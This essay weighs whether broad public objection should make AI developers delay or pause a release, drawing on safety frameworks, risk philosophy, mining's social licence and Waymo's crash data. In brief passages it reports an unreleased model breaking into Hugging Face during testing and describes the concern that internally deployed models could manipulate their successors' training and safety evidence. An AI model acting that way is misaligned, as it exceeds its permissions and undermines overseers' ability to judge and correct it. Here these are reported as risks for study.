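# Should mass public concern about an AI system lead its developers to delay or pause deployment?

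## What a deployment pause is and how release decisions are made

A deployment pause usually means that an AI developer withholds a system it could release to the public. The largest developers publish rules for these decisions, and the rules are based on safety tests. Suppose a new model passes every safety test its developer set, but a poll finds that most people do not want it released. Is their objection a reason to withhold the model, and if so, how strong a reason?

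Deployment means making a system available for use outside the team that built it. A developer facing objections has more choices than yes or no:

- A *delay* puts off a release that has not yet happened. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains, it needed more time to meet its safety standards.
- A *pause* suspends a system already in use, with the possibility of return. A company might switch off a chatbot's voice feature for a month while engineers repair it.
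- A *withdrawal* ends a system's availability with no plan to bring it back, as when a firm closes a companion app for good.
- A *restricted release* goes to selected users, or goes out with some abilities switched off. Hospitals might get a medical model that nobody else can open.

A pause takes a tool away from people who already use it, while a delay happens before anyone depends on the model. Someone who tells a pollster "don't release it" may not object to a restricted release, but the pollster can't learn this from a yes-or-no question.

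Slowing a company's research is a larger step than any of these, which all concern one system. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for new frontier models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to safety incidents, as the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Neither step by itself withdraws a product from users.

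No single company can halt the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the company's reason for not promising to stop alone: if one developer stopped to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. That argument is about stopping development and applies only partly to withholding a single product, since a company that delays one model can keep selling its others and doing research.

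### Whose objection counts as public concern

Mass public concern is objection to a particular system by a large part of the public. Objections from smaller groups who are louder or better placed can be mistaken for it. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build*, reviewed 160 sources on why organisations abandon AI systems, before or after release, and sorted the reasons into six categories. One category is stakeholder feedback, which includes both feedback the organisation asked for and unsolicited resistance. The stakeholders they list are employees, users, the people whose data a system uses, civil society, domain experts and activists, with no separate entry for the general public. Customers who do not want the product appear in a different category, which covers the organisation's internal dynamics.

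These groups know different things. An expert who warns that a model could help someone make a pathogen is describing a mechanism that testers can look for. Employees who object may have seen results that nobody outside the company has seen. Customers chose to use the product, and they usually complain about how well it works for them. Members of the public may never have used the system. They may object to its effects on their work or their children, or to a private company making the choice in the first place. Safety tests do little to address that last objection.

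Chappidi and Singh also looked at real cases from a database of AI incidents and a survey of practitioners, and found that organisations often drop systems for reasons that have little to do with ethics. On its own, then, a cancelled project is weak evidence that anyone's objection worked.

### How a developer decides on a release

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use a safety framework to decide whether to release a model. The framework is a published set of rules on which test results require safeguards or bar a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compares twelve of these frameworks. They all use capability thresholds, which are levels of skill at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer adds protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how these thresholds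 work in practice.

OpenAI first runs automated tests for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). To learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. Where it wants more evidence, experts probe the model by hand or run slower studies, some in laboratories.

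The results go into a Capabilities Report, and the company judges them against two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives real help to a novice with basic technical training who is trying to make a known biological or chemical threat. A model reaches Critical if it creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, it must also meet that standard during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first Critical rating, for Astra's cybersecurity skills.

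OpenAI then adds safeguards. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how people use it, or limit access to customers whose identity it has checked. A Safeguards Report describes these measures, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads both reports and recommends release, further testing or stronger protections, but it has no veto. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, and the board may reverse it.

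Outside assessment is the least settled step. Under the framework, OpenAI uses independent testing when it thinks a release warrants it and a suitable tester is available. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems. Timing also varies between companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked developers whether outside safety tests had finished before staff began using a model widely. The answers included "before", "after" and a partial yes that covered only the tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyber-offence.

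The other two leading frameworks are similar. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Google DeepMind does not deploy a model broadly until an internal governance body has approved a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have outside experts review them. Its original policy was firmer. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

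These procedures determine when a company must withhold a model. OpenAI's rules don't require the company to release a model that passes, so the chief executive can still withhold the unpopular model for a reason outside the framework.

### Public opinion in the safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not make public opinion a reason to hold back a model. When OpenAI judges which risks to track, it draws on academic researchers, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the rules. The framework treats the public as an audience, with OpenAI promising to publish test results and its reasons for a release "in order to facilitate public awareness". It gives a rival's conduct more formal weight than public opinion. If another developer releases a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may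 relax its own requirements, but only if it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its protections stay stronger than the rival's.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company complies with new laws in California and the European Union, goes slightly further. It rules out deployment when the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. In assessing that risk, OpenAI "may" seek input from experts "and other stakeholders", which could include a citizens' panel, but it has no duty to hold one. The framework counts users' feedback and press reports as ways to detect a safety incident. It refers to "public opinion" as something that people might use a model to manipulate.

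Anthropic says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large", and that its Risk Reports will give its reasoning on whether the benefits to the world justify the risks of deployment. Anthropic estimates these benefits and risks itself, and the policy's introduction has no provision for asking the public. However, Anthropic would prefer that third parties with authority over all the relevant developers make the final decision on whether a company's safety argument is good enough.

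Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models. In its summary, Google DeepMind says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate". Its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025), the closest it comes in these descriptions to saying that somebody must find a risk acceptable. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the latest update overall but found that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability".

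Part of the gap exists because these frameworks deal with catastrophes, while much of what people dislike about an AI product may be less severe. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would handle the problem through other policies. Anthropic likewise leaves risks short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on social effects. If most people in the imagined poll worry that children will grow attached to the model, the fact that it passed its tests does not address their worry, because the tests did not measure attachment.

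In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, should surpass people. InfoCom reports that OpenAI thinks society should decide how far it may go, but that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce a limit and what part governments would play. The *Preparedness Framework* does not give society a similar say over the release of a single model. That could change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

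### Models withheld from the public but used inside the company

A developer's employees may already be using a model that the public cannot. OpenAI divides the process into three stages: research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical tasks), and external deployment. It requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. Delaying the public release blocks only the move from internal to external deployment.

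Some of the risk arises before release. In July 2026, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. Withholding the model from customers would not have prevented the breach. Anthropic's policy describes a slower danger, in which models that do much of the work inside AI companies could have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence that staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. Google DeepMind has written that large-scale internal deployments "can also pose risk", in a passage that the website AI for Less Suffering reproduces.

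Developers have begun to write rules for this stage. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only its own staff use, and the company now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward.

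Internal use may also grow. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments increasingly to reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small and partly self-selected, since the interviewers invited 182 people and recruited many who had already written or thought about self-improving AI. The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the counts. They said that keeping a model in-house denies rivals its help and frees computing power for the company's own research, but that companies also need revenue from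 customers to satisfy their investors.

If a company keeps a model from the public and gives the freed computing power to its own researchers, the delay could speed up the work that worries people, with fewer outsiders able to notice. Someone who objects to the model's existence, or to its use in building the next one, would have to ask for more than a deployment pause.

### Four positions on the unpopular model

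Some hold that a developer needs the public's agreement before it exposes everyone to a system's effects, so broad objection is in its own right a reason to delay or pause deployment. Others reply that the decision should depend on evidence of harm, because opinion can be mistaken, and that a poll is at most a reason to look for such evidence. Those who distrust both the companies and the polls would give the decision to governments, which answer to voters and can bind every developer. Under a compromise, the developer would state a condition for release in advance and delay for a limited time while it examines the concern and replies to it.

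## The case that developers need the public's agreement

On the most demanding view of public concern, a developer that releases a model against most people's wishes does wrong even if the model never hurts anyone, because the developer has risked other people's lives without their permission. Defenders of this view can appeal to consent, to democracy, or to the idea that a company needs a community's acceptance to operate, and they can also quote the people who run AI companies.

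### Consent to risk

If your neighbour stores explosives in the cellar, you have a complaint before anything blows up. The Swedish philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, puts this as a right. Other people may not expose you to a risk of harm to your health or property unless something overrides your right against it. For an AI model, the argument runs:

1. People have a right that others not expose them to risk, unless something overrides it.
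2. Releasing a powerful model exposes people to risk, including people who never use it.
3. Only the consent of the people exposed overrides the right.
4. Most of them refuse.
5. So the developer may not release the model.

The second premise is hard to deny, because people who choose not to use a chatbot can still be the target of a fraud that somebody else wrote with it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that the people most vulnerable to AI's risks are mostly not the ones responsible for them and have little recourse.

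Hansson also explains why a good test result may not persuade objectors. In disputes over nuclear power, he writes, supporters stressed how small the risks were, while opponents questioned whether it was right to risk a calamity at all. A developer that publishes a low estimate of risk still has to explain why it may impose that risk on people who don't want it.

The argument fails at its third premise. If only consent can make it permissible to impose a risk, anyone in your town could stop you from driving or heating your house, and you could do the same to them. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two ways to avoid this. One is to say that a risk violates the right only above some threshold, and the other is to allow the risk but require compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems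 with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can justify a threshold. Asking what people *would* agree to doesn't help either, because some people guard against the worst case while others accept a risk if the odds are good, and Hansson sees no single rule that everyone would accept.

It is also hard to use consent to justify acting on a poll, because consent belongs to individuals. The other patients on a ward can't consent to your operation by voting for it. Likewise, if 70% of the public approve of a model, the other 30% still haven't consented to it. Each person's refusal also has the same force however many others refuse, so a theory that makes the majority's refusal binding makes one person's refusal binding too, and no technology could then be deployed.

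Hansson's own solution takes numbers into account. He rejects the usual rule of risk analysis, that a risk is acceptable when total benefits exceed total risks, because it lets a factory's neighbours bear the danger while everyone else gets the profit. He also rejects a rule that every risk must benefit the person who bears it, because that would stop all traffic. He concludes that the risk a person is exposed to must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". For example, I accept the risk from your driving because I may drive too, and we both benefit from the arrangement. Anthropic's stated aim, that benefits exceed costs for the world at large, is closer to the usual rule, which Hansson rejects.

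Under Hansson's rule, a developer must justify the risk to each person exposed to it. Mass objection is evidence that many people have not heard a good justification, though they may be misjudging what they stand to gain. A minority who lose badly also have a legitimate complaint, even if the model is popular. The rule therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer but does not give the public a veto.

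*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that the public also bears the risk of plane crashes and drug side effects. In those industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability protect people who have no control over the product. For AI, such protections are new or missing, so it may not yet belong to an equitable system of risk-taking. That weakens a developer's claim to release a system over public objections today. But it also suggests that the remedy could be similar protections rather than public agreement, since new airliners enter service without a poll of the people under their flight paths.

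### Risks to users and risks to bystanders

Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice takes the risk of bad advice. When only informed adults run a risk, they can fairly tell strangers who object that it's none of their business. Hansson makes the underlying point that it matters whether I risk my own life or yours to earn my fortune.

This distinction also helps assess the claims of would-be users, which a poll of objectors leaves out. A tenant who can't afford a lawyer loses something when a company withholds a model that is good at housing law. The tenant's claim is strong if the tenant bears the consequences of the model's mistakes, but much weaker if other people do. For example, wanting a voice-cloning tool doesn't entitle anyone to expose other people to fake phone calls in their children's voices.

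Some users have little choice about the risks they take. Children can't accept a risk on the same terms as adults, and nobody can accept a risk that the company has hidden. An employee whose firm installs monitoring software has little say in whether to use it. The objection is almost as strong for these people as it is for bystanders.

The argument from consent is harder to apply to jobs. Hansson's right protects people from damage to things like health and property, and losing customers to a competitor isn't ordinarily that kind of damage. A new bakery, for example, doesn't need the old bakery's consent to open. So the argument may not cover AI's effect on jobs, which is a large part of what people dislike about AI.

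### A say for everyone the decision affects

The all-affected principle covers jobs, because it is about interests of every kind. It holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, puts the intuition in the first person: "I should want to have a say in decisions that significantly affect my life." Applied to a release, the argument is:

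1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. The release of a widely used model affects the interests of nearly everyone.
3. At present the company decides alone.
4. So the company should not release the model over broad objection until the public has had its say.

*The Right to AI* (2025) makes a similar argument about systems that influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see. It warns that without public participation, unaccountable elites will control the technology. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the goal as making decisions about AI reflect the will of the people they affect, including decisions about whether to use or develop it at all.

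The public can have a say without having a veto, though. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) describe levels of public power over a company's decisions. At the first level, the company decides alone. At the second, a public process informs the company, which interprets the results as it likes. At the third, the process produces a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand. At the fourth, the decision is binding. They suggest that a company might use the third level for the release of a new model. They also warn against binding a company to a poor process, such as one with uninformed or unrepresentative participants. Most people who answer a poll about a model have had no chance to study it, so their objection is a better reason to start a public process than to treat the poll as that process's decision.

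Deciding who counts as affected is difficult. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), argued that the question is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, which depends in turn on who gets to decide. He proposes including everyone whose interests a decision might possibly affect, which gives nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. Critics accept this as the only coherent reading of the principle that those affected should have a say, but conclude that the principle then can't draw the boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. A worldwide vote on a town's parking rules would be absurd, but a worldwide vote on a frontier model is less absurd because the model may in fact reach everyone.

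Even then, a vote might be the wrong method. In a later article, *Democratically Binding* (2011), Goodin argues that an ideal democracy could let everyone vote but should still limit what they vote on. And if people get a say because their interests are at stake, equal votes are hard to justify. In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby defend weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. An ordinary poll gives the same weight to a blind person who would use the model to read the post, an illustrator who would lose commissions to it, and someone who finds it distasteful. Weighting their answers by how much each is affected could turn a majority against release into a minority, or the reverse.

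### A global product has many publics

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks and to be excited about products that use it, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to be nervous. A developer with customers on every continent would have to decide whose objections to heed.

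Opinion does not divide neatly by region. Ipsos also found that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. When Pew Research Center asked which feeling was stronger, about half of adults in Brazil, the United States and Italy said they were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten adults in any country surveyed said they were mainly excited. All these questions were about AI in general, so a developer can't tell from the answers whether Indonesians would welcome a particular model that Americans reject.

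Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and have the most trust in their own governments to regulate it. This fits Hansson's rule fairly well, since people may accept a risk more readily when they trust whoever regulates it, but the pattern doesn't prove that trust causes the optimism.

A developer can partly respect these differences by releasing a model in some countries and not others. This works for a companion app, whose effects stay mostly with its users, but not for a model that can break into computers, because someone in a country that welcomed the model can use it to attack a hospital in a country that refused it. Under the all-affected principle, both publics would count. The argument from consent favours the public that refused, since its members carry the risk and get less of the benefit.

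### Social licence

Mining companies have dealt with public refusal for longer than AI companies have. They use the term "social licence" for a community's informal, revocable acceptance of a company's activity, as distinct from legal permission. People often credit the Canadian mining executive Jim Cooney with the phrase, and in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, Cooney describes introducing it at a World Bank conference in March 1997. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'*, found earlier uses, including a Shell director's speech in June 1996. A British business inquiry was already using the phrase "licence to operate" in the early 1990s. Its director told Vanclay that he got the idea from a former BP executive, who said it was common in the extractive industries. So Cooney didn't coin the phrase, but the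 idea may well have come from mining and oil.

In Cooney's version, as CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada* reports it, a company needs both a government permit and the support of local communities and their allies. Communities can withdraw their support, and a permit does not replace it. If the same is true of AI, a developer that faces mass objection has lost one of the two approvals it needs, even if its product is lawful.

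Losing a social licence has cost mining companies a great deal. *Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (Joyce and Thomson, 2000) cites the Bougainville copper mine in the South Pacific, which conflict forced to close in the late 1980s. *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* (Franks, Davis and colleagues, 2014) examines 50 prolonged or escalated conflicts between mining companies and communities. Half involved a blockade, 21 involved a death, and 15 ended with the project suspended or abandoned. Having no chance to consent at the outset was one of the most common grievances, behind only damage to natural resources and competition for them. Interviewees put the cost of delay at roughly $20 million a week for a mine costing $3 billion to $5 billion. The owners of the Esquel project in Argentina wrote off $379 million. The researchers chose serious conflicts, so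 the figure of 15 in 50 is not a failure rate for mines in general.

These figures show that a community can make its refusal expensive for a company, but they don't show that the company has a duty to respect that refusal. Opponents of a chatbot can't physically block it the way opponents of a mine can block its only access road. If social licence is just a name for the power to disrupt, a developer can ignore critics who lack that power. To show that developers have a duty, defenders of social licence have to draw on arguments about consent or democracy. Cooney himself complains that opponents of mining now treat social licence as an inviolable principle, when companies devised it to manage their own risks.

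The comparison with a mining community is also loose. Villagers beside a mine drink water that it can pollute, while the people who object to an AI model are scattered and mostly have less at stake individually. Vanclay insists that social licence is a metaphor and that nobody should try to measure it, so no poll result marks the point at which a developer loses it. Companies can't declare that they have it either, because communities grant it, and a lack of protest doesn't prove that they have done so. High sales are also weak evidence. Owen and Kemp observe that mining companies faced strong demand for their products and public outrage at the same time.

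Mining does offer an example of how refusal can change a project. Farmers and townspeople in southern Peru feared that Anglo American's Quellaveco mine would take their water, and their protests stalled investment. A newly elected regional government brought the parties together. The company agreed to find water elsewhere and to restore the river once mining ended, and its estimate of the project's cost rose from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. Franks and colleagues also found that conflicts during planning and construction led to suspension or abandonment unusually often, in part because companies had spent less money by then. Objectors to an AI model probably have their best chance before release, for the same reason.

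### When developers call their own technology dangerous

*The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) recounts that in 2023 leading AI researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training advanced models and warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sam Altman of OpenAI has written that the governance of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks, should be "widely and fairly shared". Statements like these weaken a company's position when the public objects. An executive who has warned of catastrophe needs a stronger justification for going ahead, and can hardly dismiss the public's alarm as ignorance. Altman's statement is also awkward because OpenAI's own framework leaves the final decision on a release to its chief executive.

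However, general warnings about future AI don't apply to every product, and a company can fear superintelligence and still sell a translation tool in good conscience. The argument is stronger when the company has identified a risk in the specific system it plans to release, as OpenAI did when it gave Astra's cybersecurity skills its Critical rating. OpenAI could answer that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but the people exposed to that risk have to trust the company's own estimate.

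The obligation comes from what the executives believe about the danger, so it doesn't punish candour. A company that hid the same belief would have no better claim to release, and would add deception to the risk. A more serious defence is Anthropic's argument that a careful developer who stops alone lets careless ones set the pace. That may be true, and it is at least the kind of reason Hansson's rule requires, one that the developer could offer to the person exposed. But it doesn't show that this person has agreed to the risk.

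### Which systems the argument fits

Developers most need the public's agreement when a system endangers people who don't use it and can't avoid it, and when the harm couldn't be repaired. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of harm beyond what could realistically be repaired. For example, nobody can make a leaked medical record private again, though a bank can refund stolen money.

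A tool that identifies strangers from a photograph fits this description, as does a model that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. So does a capable model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer can't recall the copies. If most people object to a system like these, the developer should treat the objection as close to binding, unless it can show the people exposed to the risk what they gain and who would compensate them for any losses.

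Translation software for adults is at the other extreme, because people who dislike it can avoid it and most of its errors are easy to fix. A companion app for teenagers falls in between, because its users are too young to fully consent to the risk and some of the harm could last. The developer could meet much of the objection by releasing the app only to adults.

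## The case that evidence of harm, not opinion, should decide

Others argue that a developer should hold a system back when tests or incidents show that it is dangerous, not because the public fears it. They need to show only that people's fear of a technology depends on something other than how much harm it does, not that the public is stupid. If fear and harm differ in this way, a company that followed public fear would withhold some safe systems and release some harmful ones that people didn't fear.

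### What makes a technology frightening

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of people, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge how risky 30 hazards were. Participants also rated each hazard on qualities such as whether people ran the risk voluntarily, how familiar it was and how much they dreaded it. Their judgments of risk depended on much more than death rates. The more they dreaded a hazard, and the more likely they thought a mishap was to kill, the riskier they judged it. They rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but participants found them more familiar and less dreadful, and judged them less risky.

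Slovic's article *The perception gap* (2012), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that most radiation experts consider nuclear power less risky than the public does, but consider X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, more risky. People accept a risk more easily when they trust whoever manages it and can see what they gain from it.

A new AI model is likely to score badly on the same scales, because it is unfamiliar, hard for outsiders to control and, according to some of its makers, a possible cause of catastrophe. If people would fear the model about as much whether it was dangerous or harmless, the developer can learn very little from their fear about whether it is dangerous.

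### How fear spreads without new evidence

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how millions of people can come to share a fear that few of them have checked. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily think of an example. In an availability cascade, a fear seems more credible because more people are repeating it, which leads still more people to repeat it. Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this with four people and a polluted neighbourhood, and the same steps could happen with a chatbot:

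1. Ann and Ben read that a teenager came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot. They tell other parents that it is dangerous.
2. Carl has his doubts, but he doesn't want to seem callous about a child, so he agrees with them.
3. Dina knows nothing about the chatbot. She hears three parents call it dangerous, doesn't realise that Carl was pretending, and concludes that they can't all be wrong.
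4. Reporters write about the worried parents. More people can now think of an example, so the next parent is easier to convince.

A pollster who called these parents would count four objections, but all four come from one news story. The parents weren't foolish, since, as Kuran and Sunstein point out, it is reasonable to rely on other people when you know little yourself, and to care what they think of you.

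One example is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar would develop cancer from it. The television programme *60 Minutes* ran the story with a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then schools and shops had removed apples, and growers in Washington State alone lost at least $125 million in six months. The manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States later that year. The EPA eventually lowered its estimate to one in 250,000.

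Alar is a less clear example of a needless withdrawal than it first appears. Kuran and Sunstein concede that one in 250,000 is not a trivial risk, and they cite two writers who defended the science behind the scare. The manufacturer also seems to have withdrawn Alar partly to avoid a legal fight over whether it could keep selling it. But the first estimate of the risk, which caused sales to collapse, was about 60 times the EPA's final one.

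Cascades can also spread false reassurance. If it's embarrassing or risky to admit a worry, people may keep quiet, and others may take their silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. So a developer who refuses to treat alarm as proof of danger can't treat a lack of complaints as proof of safety either.

### Alarm and priorities

Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, argued in a 1993 book that public alarm leads governments to spend heavily on some small risks while neglecting larger ones. *Regulating Risks* (Pollak, 1995) summarises the elements of Breyer's "vicious circle" as public perceptions, congressional politics and technical uncertainty. Voters fear a hazard, Congress responds to the voters, and regulators must act before the science is clear.

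In the late 1980s, the public and experts had different priorities. Bostrom, in *Risk Perceptions*, describes a 1987 study in which EPA experts put radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public put chemical waste and water pollution first. Kuran and Sunstein report that by 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to cleaning up waste sites, under a law it passed after an outcry over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside an old chemical dump. They write that later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents. Smoking was killing about 400,000 Americans a year, and for much of this period the government did little beyond issuing health warnings.

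AI companies have to set priorities because their safety teams have limited time. If engineers spend a month making a chatbot's voice less eerie because eeriness draws the most complaints, they have one less month to find out whether the chatbot helps criminals break into hospital computer systems.

Breyer wanted to give more of these decisions to expert civil servants insulated from politics. According to a Harvard law journal's note on his book, *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1994), Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist" at his 1994 confirmation hearings. The judge Stephen Williams, in a review also called *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, admired Breyer's account of the problem but quoted a joke that his solution was always "a room full of people as smart as he is". Breyer's remedy suits AI companies less well than his diagnosis does, because the experts who decide on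 a release, unlike Breyer's civil servants, usually work for the company that will profit from it.

Holding a system back can also cause harm. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nobody can take precautions against every risk, because each precaution creates new hazards. For example, after TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, fear of terrorism led to costly new airport security, although none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that the measures may have increased deaths, because they discouraged flying, and driving is much more dangerous.

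### People who don't know they would benefit

A developer that counts objections will tend to give too little weight to a system's benefits, even if everyone answers polls honestly. People who fear the system can sign a petition against it, but many of the people it would help don't know they have a reason to support it. For example, if a hospital goes without a model that spots early tumours, a patient whose tumour it would have found never learns that the model could have helped.

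In the Governors Highway Safety Association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who runs the association, similarly complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause.

### Waymo's crash record and its reputation

The driverless taxi company Waymo is a useful test because it has published enough data to compare its safety record with public opinion of its cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

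In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car, and 71% said "not too" or "not at all" (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). In another survey of 8,567 adults, only 22% said they would feel comfortable walking or cycling near one (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). A pedestrian may tell a pollster that the cars make her nervous without knowing that one of them braked for her when a tired driver wouldn't have.

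Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of everyone else. Some of that gap probably exists because nervous people never book a ride. Neither survey's comfort question was about whether companies should take the cars off the road, so the 71% can't all be counted as objectors.

Waymo produced the 82% figure itself, and the comparison leaves out several things:

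- It covers city streets only. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare.
- It has no separate figure for deaths, because Waymo hasn't driven far enough for a reliable one.
- It combines years of different software, so it may not describe the cars now on the road.
- It compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

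For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. Because robotaxi companies report scrapes that most people would ignore, the researchers judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, which took some guesswork. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). In Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

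The two estimates for injuries are very close, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles. Jacobs adds in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that Waymo's cars tend to use slower streets, where crashes do less damage. That could explain part of Waymo's advantage, but probably not a difference this large. On this evidence, it would be a mistake to take Waymo off city streets because most people feel uneasy. Waymo's own figures imply that there would be about three more injury crashes for every million miles if its passengers went by ordinary car instead.

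On freeways, however, Waymo's cars have had safety problems. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to improve how the cars handled roadworks and floods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). It began restoring the service in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and in another incident a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

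The ban is consistent with the view that evidence of harm should decide. California acted on specific failures without waiting for an injury, and it let the street service continue. The 82% figure was not a reason to reject the ban, because it doesn't cover freeways.

### Values that a death count leaves out

Slovic drew a different lesson from his own research, concluding that ordinary people have consistent and reasonable views about risk and consider more factors than most experts do, including the chance of a catastrophe and the danger to future generations. They can also reasonably object more, as Hansson does, to a danger that its victims didn't choose.

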